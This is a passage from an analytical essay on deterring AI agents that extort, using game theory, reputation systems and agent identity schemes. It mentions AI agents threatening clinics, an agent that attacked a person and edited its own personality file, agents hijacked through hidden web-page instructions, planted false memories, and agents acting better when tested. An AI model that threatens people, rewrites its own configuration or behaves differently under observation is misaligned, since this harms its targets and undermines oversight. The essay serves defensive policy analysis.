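Kreps and Wilson analysed a version of their game in which the same rival meets the chain repeatedly and either side may be strong. A strong rival enters the market even when it expects a fight. This gives an ordinary rival a reason to keep entering, because staying out even once would reveal that it is not strong. The result resembles a war of attrition in which each side will probably hold out in each round but may give in. The two can go on hurting each other for a long time, even if both started out nearly certain to lose money in the short run.

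A company that runs purchasing agents for thousands of clinics would be in the rival's position, because refusing to pay now affects how many threats it gets later. A single clinic that expects to be threatened only once would not be in that position, and it does better to pay if the threatener is credible. Clinics could pool their reputations by using the same provider and having it announce that none of its agents will pay. But this works only if threateners can tell which agents belong to the provider and the provider can stop its customers from paying separately.

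Governments try to do this for whole classes of target. North Carolina and Florida bar public bodies from paying ransomware demands. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to extend a ban on payments to the whole public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure, and to make other businesses tell the authorities before they pay. Since May 2025, Australia has required larger businesses to report payments within 72 hours, but it doesn't forbid them. American sanctions instead apply to named people and groups. The US Treasury sanctioned LockBit's alleged leader in May 2024, so a company that pays LockBit may be breaking the law. Here attribution lowers p directly, because a victim that might pay an unknown group has a legal reason not to pay LockBit.

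A ban on paying makes a target's refusal more credible because the target would be penalized for paying. But it also gives a target that pays anyway a reason to hide the payment, and it won't deter threateners who expect targets to evade it. The United States has long had a policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers, but when the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins reviewed the evidence for the RAND Corporation in 2018, he found no clear sign that the policy had deterred kidnappings of Americans. Kidnappers may not have believed the policy, may not have known their captives' nationality, or may have wanted something other than money.

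An AI agent could in principle make a firmer promise not to pay than a government can. If its payment tool cannot send money to an address that has appeared in a threat, pressuring the agent will not produce a payment. The threatener still has to know about this restriction, and the clinics' human manager, who can pay by other means, has to be just as firm in refusing.

### Does extortion die out in a population?

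The argument so far applies to a threatener that calculates what benefits it. Selection could remove extortionists even if nobody calculates, and a large literature on the iterated prisoner's dilemma is relevant to whether it would. In this game, the same two players meet for many rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

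Most researchers had assumed that neither player could force an unequal split on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one can. Player X can choose a strategy that guarantees

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever Y does. Here s_X and s_Y are the average scores, P is the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

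The strategy depends only on the previous round. In one version with χ = 3, X cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated last time, 1/2 if only X did, 7/26 if only Y did, and 0 if neither did. Y can raise its own score only by cooperating more, and this raises X's score three times as fast. Y does best by always cooperating, in which case X averages 3.73 and Y averages 1.91. Such strategies are part of a larger class called zero-determinant strategies, named for a step in the proof where a determinant becomes zero.

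The word "extortion" is misleading here, at least if mutual defection stands for having no dealings, because Y ends up with 1.91 rather than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. By the never-dealt test this is very hard bargaining, and the stranger who threatens to flood the clinics' booking page is doing something worse. Real threats do share the same structure, in which one side fixes a policy and the other side's best reply is to give in.

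Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. The first only adjusts its own behaviour to increase its score, and it will drift towards full cooperation even if the extorter, X, sets a strategy and then stops paying attention. The second understands that X chose the strategy and could change it. This victim faces an ultimatum, and it may refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that X will ask for less. Refusing achieves nothing if X has stopped paying attention. An agent that developers train purely to maximize its own returns is worryingly similar to the first kind of victim.

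But a strategy can beat each opponent and still fail in a population. If extortion succeeds, more players copy it, and extortioners then meet each other more often. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that two extortioners hold each other down to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. They also studied a related coercive strategy that forces any opponent's score to 2. They matched it against win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. The coercive strategy wins by about 2.45 to 2, but win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 when they play each other. In simulations with 1,024 agents, they drove the coercive strategy to extinction although they lost every encounter with it.

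Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, let players choose among all strategies that remember one round. Extortion did well only in very small populations, and with their parameters it lost its advantage once there were more than ten players. Success depends on being ahead of others, so lowering one rival's score helps almost as much as raising one's own in a tiny population, but makes hardly any difference in a large one, where many other rivals remain. Extortioners still had a lasting effect in large populations, because they could displace players that always defect, and cooperative strategies then displaced the extortioners.

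Forgiving strategies win in larger populations. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) identifies "generous" zero-determinant strategies. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation, unlike an extortioner, who claims the larger share of any gain. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resist replacement by others and can replace any zero-determinant strategy that does not cooperate.

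This reassurance depends on extortioners having to deal with one another. The stranger writing to the dental clinics has no reason to write to other extortionists. Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members meet only members of the other. In that model, extortion can last even when both populations are large, provided the extorting side adapts more slowly. The faster side adjusts to the behaviour it faces, and its best response to a fixed extortioner is to cooperate. In one simulation, the slow side ended up with more than 90 percent of the surplus. A slow side that adapts too readily loses its advantage, because once its victims cooperate unconditionally, it is tempted to defect outright, which removes their reason to cooperate.

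For agents, the result means that frequent updating, usually a strength, can be a weakness. Developers may update a purchasing agent every few weeks to improve its results, whereas an extortionist can leave the same crude script running for a year. If the updates respond only to what each dealing earned, the purchasing agent will learn to give in. The model is about repeated bargaining, so it would be a stretch to apply its 90 percent figure to single threats from strangers. But the direction of the effect is worth taking seriously, and it favours targets that hold to a policy over targets that optimize each case. *Outlearning extortioners* makes the corresponding case for the iterated game, where "unbending" players can steer a learning extortioner towards fairness.

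Laboratory experiments suggest that extortion can work on people under similar conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports games between people and computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs finished above the mutual-cooperation payoff. After some learning, people cooperated about equally often with both kinds. One plausible reason is that punishing or shaming a program is pointless if it will not change. Press and Dyson's victim is in the same position when X's strategy is fixed.

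### When extortioners recognise one another

Extortioners could avoid their main weakness in a single population by not extorting each other. Adami and Hintze tested a strategy that reads a tag on each opponent, cooperates with those that carry its own tag, and coerces everyone else. Against players that always defect, this strategy takes over if it starts with more than 20 percent of the population.

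The tagged strategy's advantage comes from being the only one that can recognise its own kind. If the opposing players can also recognise their own kind, cooperate with one another and defect against the tagged strategy, it has to start with more than 69 percent of the population to win. Others can also copy the tag and receive the favourable treatment without returning it, so the extortioners have to agree on a new one. Adami and Hintze expect an arms race and think any such advantage would be short-lived.

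In an open agent ecosystem, a persistent name can serve as a tag, and a record of past threats could help extortionists find partners who will not object to extortion. But everyone else can use a public record in the same way. In Adami and Hintze's model, that moves the advantage from whoever can recognise its own kind to whoever is more numerous, which favours decent agents if they are the majority when the record begins. Private signals among extortionists would be worse, because only they could read them. The 20 and 69 percent thresholds come from particular payoffs, so the same figures should not be expected in a real market.

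### Selection for spite

In the chain-store model, a tiny chance that a threatener enjoys punishing refusals lets ordinary threateners profit by acting as if they enjoy it too. Selection might also produce agents that really do enjoy it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. A vengeful agent that harms those who have wronged it is spiteful in this sense, but one that punishes only to deter further offences is not.

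Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour spite because spite works as a commitment device. An agent that wants to hurt those who refuse it will follow through even when doing so harms its own interests, so others who recognise this will give in more often. The agent then scores well, and training strengthens its spite. This only works if other agents know, or at least suspect, that the agent is spiteful. Macé and colleagues doubt that they usually will, since they may know little about how the agent acquired its preferences. A detailed public record of punished refusals would supply some of the missing information, so training might favour spite when it otherwise would not.

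Selection can also favor threateners without any reputation. If developers keep whichever agent does best in a group, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. This effect helped extortioners in the very small populations that Hilbe and colleagues studied. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports much the same finding from experiments. A marketplace that gives most of its traffic to the top-ranked agent in each category could unintentionally create this pressure.

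Macé and colleagues propose that developers select agents on their absolute scores, replace zero-sum games in training with tasks that teach the same skills, and search for situations that bring out spiteful behaviour. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment in which spite evolved in this way. They also note that an agent known to be less spiteful might receive worse offers, though they expect the effect to be small.

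Removing spite without removing the willingness to punish is harder. Agents that never penalize anyone cannot deter threats, and from outside, a justified penalty can look just like revenge. Training can also hide the difference. Macé and colleagues describe agents that learn to cooperate because any defection would bring permanent retaliation. As long as everyone cooperates, nobody retaliates, so training cannot correct a punishment that is far too harsh. Such an agent could have a clean record until another agent first defected against it, perhaps by mistake.

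## To whom or what should an AI agent's reputation attach?

Suppose the clinics report the agent's threat to fill their booking page with fake appointments. The report has to be filed against some name, and there are five candidates.

The message came from an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for identifying agents, defines an instance as roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. The instance ran under a configuration, which consisted of its instructions, tools and any memory from earlier sessions. The configuration used a model that thousands of unrelated agents may share. An operator put these together, and a principal was going to receive the $100, though in plain extortion the operator and the principal are probably the same person.

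| Layer | What its record predicts | Who loses from a bad record | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | what the same session will do next | almost nobody, once the session ends | trivial: open a new session |
| Configuration | how other instances with the same settings will behave | the operator, who has to change the settings | easy: edit a file |
| Model | what agents built on it will do if someone tells them to threaten | its developer and all its other users | easy, if the operator can rent another |
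| Operator | what the operator will order or tolerate next | the operator, across all its agents | hard for a registered company, easy for an anonymous account |
| Principal | whether threats on this party's behalf will continue | the person or organisation that gains from them | very hard for a person, easier for a shell company |

Keeping a reputation record for each model would provide some information, since the models that Smith and colleagues told to coerce others differed greatly in how often they made threats. But most operators never ask for threats, and refusing every agent built on an offending model would penalize those operators too. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that most of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on three model families. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats a fingerprint of a model's weights as only a "partial identifier",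 because all agents built on the same release share it.

The configuration is probably a better guide to an agent's conduct. In Compassion in Machine Learning's tests, giving the same models a new job title made them threaten more often. But an operator can change a configuration by editing one line, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could edit its own personality file.

A record of a single instance is mostly useful as evidence. Chan and colleagues want IDs at this level because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. An investigator who can tell the sessions apart is more likely to find out what happened.

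Penalties work best against operators and principals, who have money and other business to lose. Deciding which of them to penalize may take investigation. If a contractor's careless instructions led to the threat, its other customers would want to know. If a customer ordered the threat but only the contractor's record showed it, the customer could hire a new contractor and continue making threats.

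The layers that best predict an agent's behaviour, such as its model and configuration, are also the easiest to replace. Penalties have more effect on operators and principals, but an operator's record predicts a given agent's behaviour only loosely because one operator may run hundreds of different agents. A sensible record would attribute each incident to the operator, and also to the principal if it gave the order, and would note the model and configuration. The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose could support this, since each combines an identifier with any useful information about the agent and can link to past incidents involving one instance, one user or every version of a system.

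### How an identity layer works

An identity layer lets the recipient of a message check whom it is dealing with. Designs vary, but most combine four parts.

The first is a register. The operator generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and registers the public key under an identifier. The registrar may also check and record facts about the operator, such as its company number.

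The agent then signs each message by using the private key to compute a signature from the text. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text, since the signature no longer matches if a word is changed. The signed text should also include the time and the recipient, so that the receiver can tell if someone has copied an old message and sent it again.

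A delegation credential connects the agent to its principal. The clinics might sign a statement that the holder of this key may buy dental supplies for them, up to $500 per order, until the end of December. A supplier checks the clinics' signature on the credential and the agent's signature on the order. If the agent hires a second agent, it can sign a credential giving that agent part of its authority, so the supplier can follow the signatures back to the clinics.

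Finally, the clinics need a way to revoke the credential if the agent misbehaves or someone steals its key. They can add the credential to a public list that suppliers check before accepting an order. They can also issue credentials that expire after an hour, and revoke one by not renewing it.

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that an ID system has to withstand. An attacker may alter an ID in transit, which encrypted connections guard against, or forge one in somebody else's name, which signatures guard against. An attacker may also attach a genuine ID to messages from their own agent, so the ID has to be tied to each message. Even with these protections, the information in the ID may be wrong because the operator made a mistake or failed to update it.

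The chain of signatures is particularly useful when agents create other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up several sub-agents with different companies and has each make scam phone calls. If every sub-agent's ID links to the agent that created it, investigators can trace a single call back to the user. A user can avoid this by copying the instructions into a fresh session by hand, which leaves no link.

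A signature shows which key signed a message, but not who decided to send it. An attacker who hijacks a supplier's agent through instructions hidden in a web page can make it sign a threat with a valid key.

An agent can also evade the whole system by sending its threat unsigned, so an identity layer changes little until recipients treat unsigned messages differently. Chan and colleagues compare this with HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a lower limit on how many requests they can make. The clinics could require an ID from anyone who makes more than three bookings an hour. Patients would hardly notice, and an unknown agent without an ID could no longer flood the booking page, so its threat to do so would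 be much weaker.

### Four schemes in progress

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public ledger that no single company controls. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote it, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It went live on 29 January 2026, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) calls it the first widely adopted standard of its kind.

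The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token linked to a file that describes it. The Reputation Registry holds short feedback entries from clients, with fuller evidence stored elsewhere. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who repeat the work and lose a deposit if they report falsely. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working copy of the Validation Registry on the main networks it studied.

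The design has some large gaps as a defence against threats. An agent's token is transferable, so a threatener can buy one with a clean history. Anyone can register, and *Web3 x AI Agents* found single accounts that had registered many agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes "protocol identity" from "economic identity" and finds that ERC-8004 provides only the first. A partner can confirm that it is dealing with the same token as last month, but not that the same party controls it. Feedback is also meant to come from clients, and the target of an extortion attempt hasn't bought anything, so a marketplace that turns feedback into scores would have to decide whether to count the clinics' complaint.

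The registries have had little substantive use so far. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites two studies of early registrations, one of which found that many were placeholders rather than active agents. The paper argues that a useful identity would link an agent's operator, network address, model version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still working out what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the IETF's 127th meeting. Two working groups, OAuth (on delegated access) and WIMSE (on identities for software that runs across several systems), discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. A separate exploratory session,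 AUDIT, covered delegation and tracing what agents do.

Flanagan also stresses that a service can confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who gave it that authority. This is enough to let a well-behaved agent in. But if the agent later makes threats, somebody has to be able to find out who authorised it, or at least recognise the same person next time.

Individuals have also submitted designs to the IETF. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federation of registries that would give agents lasting identities. An earlier version anchored these identities in hardware, which is harder to copy than a key in a file. The October 2026 revision is still an individual submission without the backing of a working group.

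China has moved faster, publishing seven national standards for connecting agents in 2026, including one for identity codes and one for identity management. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that over 2,000 agents in key industries received codes at a conference in Beijing. The standards are only guidance for now, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, warns that the standards authority intends to make the identity codes mandatory, which would affect who can sell agents in China. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, the country's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not specify how a recipient will authenticate an agent or confirm its authority.

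Anni Lehari, who leads the Estonian government's project on AI agents, says that its system has to link an agent to the person it acts for, who stays responsible (ERR News, *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*). She says that agents won't get personal codes. Prime Minister Kristen Michal had said in June 2026 that Estonia would be the first country to give agents their own identities (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026), but Lehari has since described that announcement as a communications tactic. The project has €1 million and runs until the end of 2028.

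*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gives a personal account of the design under discussion. A person would request one extra identity for use by machines, with a code in the same format as a personal code but from a separate series and register. The person could then permit any of their agents to do particular things under that identity, and could replace the software as often as they liked while keeping the same identity.

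Of the four designs, this one makes it clearest who bears the penalty for a threat. But a partner learns very little from it about how the software will behave, and a foreign extortionist has no reason to apply for an Estonian code.

### The case against giving agents reputations

Hu and colleagues think that most of these schemes apply an institution made for people to agents that cannot support it. They argue that reputation is a loop in which others observe and record someone's conduct, the record affects who will deal with that person, and the prospect of losing trust changes what the person does next. They list eight conditions that this loop needs and argue that agents built on language models do not meet them. The last column of the table adds possible substitutes.

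| Condition | Why an AI agent may lack it | Who or what could supply it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | an operator can swap every part behind the same name | an operator with a verified legal identity |
| Past conduct predicts future conduct | instructions and models change, and personas drift | the operator's habits, to some extent |
| Repeated dealings | a different configuration may turn up next time | an operator that stays in business |
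| Memory | sessions reset, and others can edit stored memories | the record and the operator |
| Observable conduct | an agent may behave better when it is being tested | targets and partners who report what they see |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | a lower rating changes nothing inside the model | the operator, who loses income |
| An identity that is costly to replace | a new copy costs almost nothing | a verified operator, or a deposit |
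| Others learn from an offender's fate | each agent sees only its own session | operators who read the record |

The second step in the argument is that an agent, as Hu and colleagues describe it, is a bundle of parts (model, coordinating code, memory, instructions, tools and current context) that an operator can replace one by one. Chan and colleagues had compared agent IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Hu and colleagues argue that the comparison fails because changes to an aircraft leave traces and require recertification, whereas an agent's configuration can change silently.

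Experiments show how much changes to an agent's persona or memory can matter. In one, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, attackers planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, with a 98.2 percent success rate.

They argue that punishment is no more effective. In the "virtual jail" they imagine, someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may produce remorseful text and promise to do better, but it retains none of this after its context resets.

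Hu and colleagues conclude that a reputation score for an agent can be worse than no score. People trust a highly rated agent with more important tasks, even though the configuration that earned the rating may no longer be in use. Blame for failures also shifts from operators, whom governments could regulate, to the score, for which nobody is accountable.

Hu and colleagues accept that punishing operators works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. But as chains of delegation grow longer, they expect the person at the end to take the blame for decisions that person barely understood or controlled. Some agents may have no principal, such as those created by other agents or abandoned while still running. Hu and colleagues would therefore rely on real-time monitoring and on limits built into the systems that agents use.

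### Must the agent itself mind?

Hu and colleagues' description of how agents are built is convincing. It is less clear that the agent itself has to meet all eight conditions, and their answer to one objection suggests that it does not. The objection is that companies have reputations even though they have no bodies and feel nothing. They reply that a company's reputation rests on people, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. By the same reasoning, an agent's reputation can rest on its operator.

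Deterrence then needs an operator who reads the record and expects to lose money. Selection needs even less, because an operator who sees an agent's income fall can withdraw the agent without knowing why it fell. The coercive strategy that died out in Adami and Hintze's simulations was a fixed rule that did not change in response to losses. So neither deterrence nor selection requires the agent to have memory, be sensitive to sanctions, or learn from what happens to others.

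A deposit can provide some of the same deterrence when nobody knows who the operator is. If an agent has to put down $5,000 before it can use a booking service, and forfeits the money on proof of a threat, whoever paid bears the loss. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make it uneconomical to run many false identities, but they object that deposits replace reputation with economic regulation and do nothing about agents whose behaviour changes. The second objection is more serious than the first, which hardly matters if the aim is to make threats unprofitable.

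Hu and colleagues also want rules to target operators rather than agents, so the disagreement is largely about how long rules will be able to reach operators. They predict that agents without an accountable principal will become common. They support this prediction with examples, such as agents that control their own cryptocurrency wallets, rather than with counts.

### Where the objection still holds

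An operator can gain trust with one configuration and then switch to another. Suppose the clinics accept bulk bookings only from agents with a good record. A new agent makes honest bookings for a month, and then its operator rewrites the instructions and sends threats to a hundred clinics in the same minute. At the earlier rate of $45 per threat, this earns $4,500 before the first report has any effect. If the record belongs to the operator, one with a steady business will probably lose more than that afterwards, but one that opened its account a month ago may still profit. Hu and colleagues add that agents can build a record within hours through many small transactions, so requiring a long list of past dealings offers little protection.

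One remedy they discuss is to bind an agent's identity to its configuration. The record would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory, and any change to these would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how fine-grained the fingerprint should be. Including memory would mean that an agent that remembers its customers loses its reputation after every conversation, while excluding it would let someone plant false memories that change the agent's behavior without affecting its record. A marketplace could respond to changed instructions or tools with temporary limits instead of erasing the record, but honest operators update their agents all the time and would often run into those limits.

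The objection also holds when nobody can reach an operator, either because the agent has none or because the operator is anonymous, like the person who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Partners can still exclude such an agent by name, and if it has to pay for its own computing, exclusion may eventually shut it down. As with any agent that funds itself through extortion, though, this works only if its suppliers also refuse to deal with it.

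Hu and colleagues discuss one possible answer, the "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel and colleagues proposed in 2026. AI systems would run this legal entity and people would own it. It could hold property and be sued, so victims would have assets to claim against even if no person had approved the threat. The proposal helps only with agents whose owners register them.

Even an honest operator who is easy to find can have its agent hijacked. If a stranger uses a supplier's hijacked agent to threaten the clinics, a record against the supplier punishes the wrong party. The record does give suppliers a reason to secure their agents, and others can learn from it that this one is currently unsafe. But partners should treat a supplier that fixed a security hole differently from one that ordered a threat, and a single score can't show the difference. Chan and colleagues write that an ID should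 probably never be the only evidence in an investigation, partly because innocent users may be unable to show that someone misused theirs.

### What identification costs

People lose some privacy when agents are tied to them, including the great majority who never threaten anyone. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs to know all of this, but an identifier that stays the same across services would let someone combine what each company knows. Chan and colleagues say the times and details in incident reports may identify a user even without a name attached. They also worry that companies will rank users by whatever seems to correlate with fraud and unfairly turn some of them away.

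A register could reduce the loss of privacy by showing partners only a pseudonym and its record. The registrar would know the person's name and reveal it only to a court. Partners could still refuse to deal with anyone with a record of making threats, as long as the registrar gave each person just one pseudonym. But a single pseudonym would make it easier to connect a person's activities. The registrar's list of names would also be valuable to thieves and to governments that want to know who is behind an agent.

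Small operators who run agents on their own computers have no large company to issue IDs for them. Chan and colleagues warn that services might lock these people out or push them towards a big provider. They suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which issues websites' security certificates automatically and for free. But extortionists could also get such IDs quickly and for free. Requiring deposits could exclude small operators instead, because $5,000 is a trivial sum for a large company but may be more than a student can afford.

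Identity data can also help threateners choose their targets. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users. Delegation credentials may be the most useful data for extortion. If a credential allows the clinics' agent to spend up to $500 without approval, a stranger who sees it knows how much to demand, and a public register of agents that buy for dental clinics would give threateners a list of potential targets. A supplier only needs to know that a particular order is within the limit, and cryptographic methods can prove this without revealing the limit. The clinics' agent could also insist on seeing a stranger's credentials before it shows any of its own.

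## What happens if an agent can drop its name and start again?

Suppose the clinics report the stranger that threatened them, and within a day no supplier will deal with it. Its operator can register a new name and carry on, leaving the bad record attached to the old one. This is called whitewashing. It limits every penalty that works through a name, because a bad record can never harm an agent more than replacing its name would.

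In the earlier calculation, each threat earns $45 and others trace it 30 percent of the time, so the threatener must stand to lose more than $150 to be deterred. If it can spend $30 on a new name that does everything the old one did, then L is at most $30, however much business the old name had. The expected penalty is at most $9, and each threat still makes a profit of at least $36. Names can be far cheaper than this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* records that somebody registered 182 agents on ERC-8004 in a single transaction.

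Partners can make whitewashing less attractive by treating new names worse than old ones. But this also hurts newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much honest newcomers have to suffer. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Players see only their partner's current name and its public history. Changing names is free, and nobody can tell a player with a new name from a real newcomer.

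If players couldn't change names, a mild rule would be enough to keep everyone cooperating. Each player would cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A defector would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round if it were still playing, so defection would bring no expected gain as long as no more than half of the players left each round. Players would trust newcomers immediately and punish an accidental defection for only one round.

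This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and meet a trusting partner in the next round. The whole population could instead stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects. In theory this deters everyone, but a single accidental defection, such as a mistyped key, would end cooperation permanently. Shorter collective punishments fail too, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

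Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates when it meets a veteran in good standing, but in some rounds the veteran defects, which gives the newcomer −1 and the veteran 2. A random public signal determines which rounds these are. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans.

Dues have to be just frequent enough to make whitewashing unprofitable. Defecting and returning under a new name gains a player 1. If the next round is one in which veterans collect dues, the player loses 2 when it meets a veteran, because it gets −1 instead of 1. It loses 1 when it meets a newcomer, because under its old name it could have collected dues itself. This averages out at 2 − α, and there is a 1 − α chance that the player is still in the game. With a large population and very few mistakes, veterans therefore have to collect dues with probability

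1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this is about 58 percent.

Dues lower a newcomer's payoff by 2 but raise the veteran's by only 1, so together they lose 1. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about half a percent when 1 percent of players leave each round, 5 percent when 10 percent leave, and 14 percent when a quarter leave. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) similarly found that penalizing all newcomers significantly reduced performance only when turnover was high.

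Turnover among AI agents depends on what a name refers to. If an operator creates a new sub-agent with its own name for every task, nearly every agent is a newcomer and dues would be very wasteful. An operator that uses one name for all its sub-agents pays dues only once.

People already have informal ways of making newcomers take more of the risk in a trade. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first.

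### Why other rules don't do much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one that penalizes newcomers, although it seems unfair to penalize them for offences that somebody else committed. Their proof covers large populations in which players occasionally make mistakes and fewer than 30 percent leave each round.

A system can stop players from defecting and returning under a new name only if veterans are, on average, better off than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Making newcomers start with trivial transactions among themselves also creates a gap, but nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

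Collecting dues only after a round in which somebody defected would spare newcomers some dues in a small group, but few in a large one, where somebody defects by accident in nearly every round. Dues could also rise with the number of defections, but one player's defection hardly changes the total, so it hardly affects how that player is treated when it returns.

The costs may be higher for threats than in the model, because everyone in the model sees every defection, while most threats go untraced. Starting again would have to cost $150, compared with $45 if others traced every threat, so honest newcomers pay more than three times as much.

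### A pseudonym that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to let people stay anonymous but stop them from replacing their names. An intermediary gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonym for each "arena", such as one auction site or a group of support forums. People can still use other names, but partners distrust anyone who does, since the only reason to prefer such a name is to be able to abandon it. Newcomers with the special pseudonym can be trusted from the start, as if names were fixed. Moore (2018), writing about online discussion, likewise says that a durable identity has to be stable within its context but need not be a real name.

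The intermediary can issue pseudonyms without knowing who holds which one. The applicant generates a new pair of cryptographic keys, disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends the disguised key to the intermediary with a signature from their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has no pseudonym in the arena yet, then signs the disguised key without being able to read it. The applicant removes the random number, which leaves the intermediary's valid signature on the new public key. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary could still guess who holds a pseudonym that appears immediately after an application, so applicants should wait a random length of time before using theirs.

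For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to go to the operator or principal, since one person can run any number of agents. A company that can set up subsidiaries might get several pseudonyms. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to lend their identities to others, but an extortionist could offer them money to do so.

If the arena covered every booking service, a threatener reported by the dental clinics could not move on to a chain of physiotherapists. But in a wider arena, a single pseudonym connects more of a person's activities. The scheme can exclude a threatener permanently, but it can't make one pay damages, because the intermediary doesn't know who holds a pseudonym and so a court can't find out.

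### When a good name is worth betraying

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players gain the same amount from defecting whatever their reputation. In practice, people entrust more to a partner with a good reputation, who can therefore steal more. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the term "oscillation" for building up a reputation and then exploiting it, possibly repeatedly. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli analyse when an agent gains from doing this.

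They describe an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. F is how good its ratings are, and M, for maturity, is how much evidence supports them. F and M together determine v(F, M), the volume of business that others entrust to the agent. In their numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so a perfect rating based on very few dealings attracts little business.

In each period the agent can work honestly or betray its customers. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f on every dollar of business, and it can spend money on quality to improve its future ratings. If it betrays them, it keeps a share θ of the business it is handling, pays a reset cost κ^R, and starts again with low values of F and M. A marketplace may also require a stake, a deposit equal to a share κ^S of the agent's business, which the marketplace confiscates (slashes) after a betrayal. Keeping a dollar locked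 up costs i per period, and a dollar in the next period is worth β today.

The condition for honesty is simplest if reputations change so slowly that an agent that starts again stays near the bottom, with business v_reset, and then works honestly. The agent then stays honest if

(θ − κ^S)·v − κ^R < (f − i·κ^S)·(v − β·v_reset)/(1 − β)

The left side is the immediate profit from betrayal. The right side is the honest income that the agent gives up.

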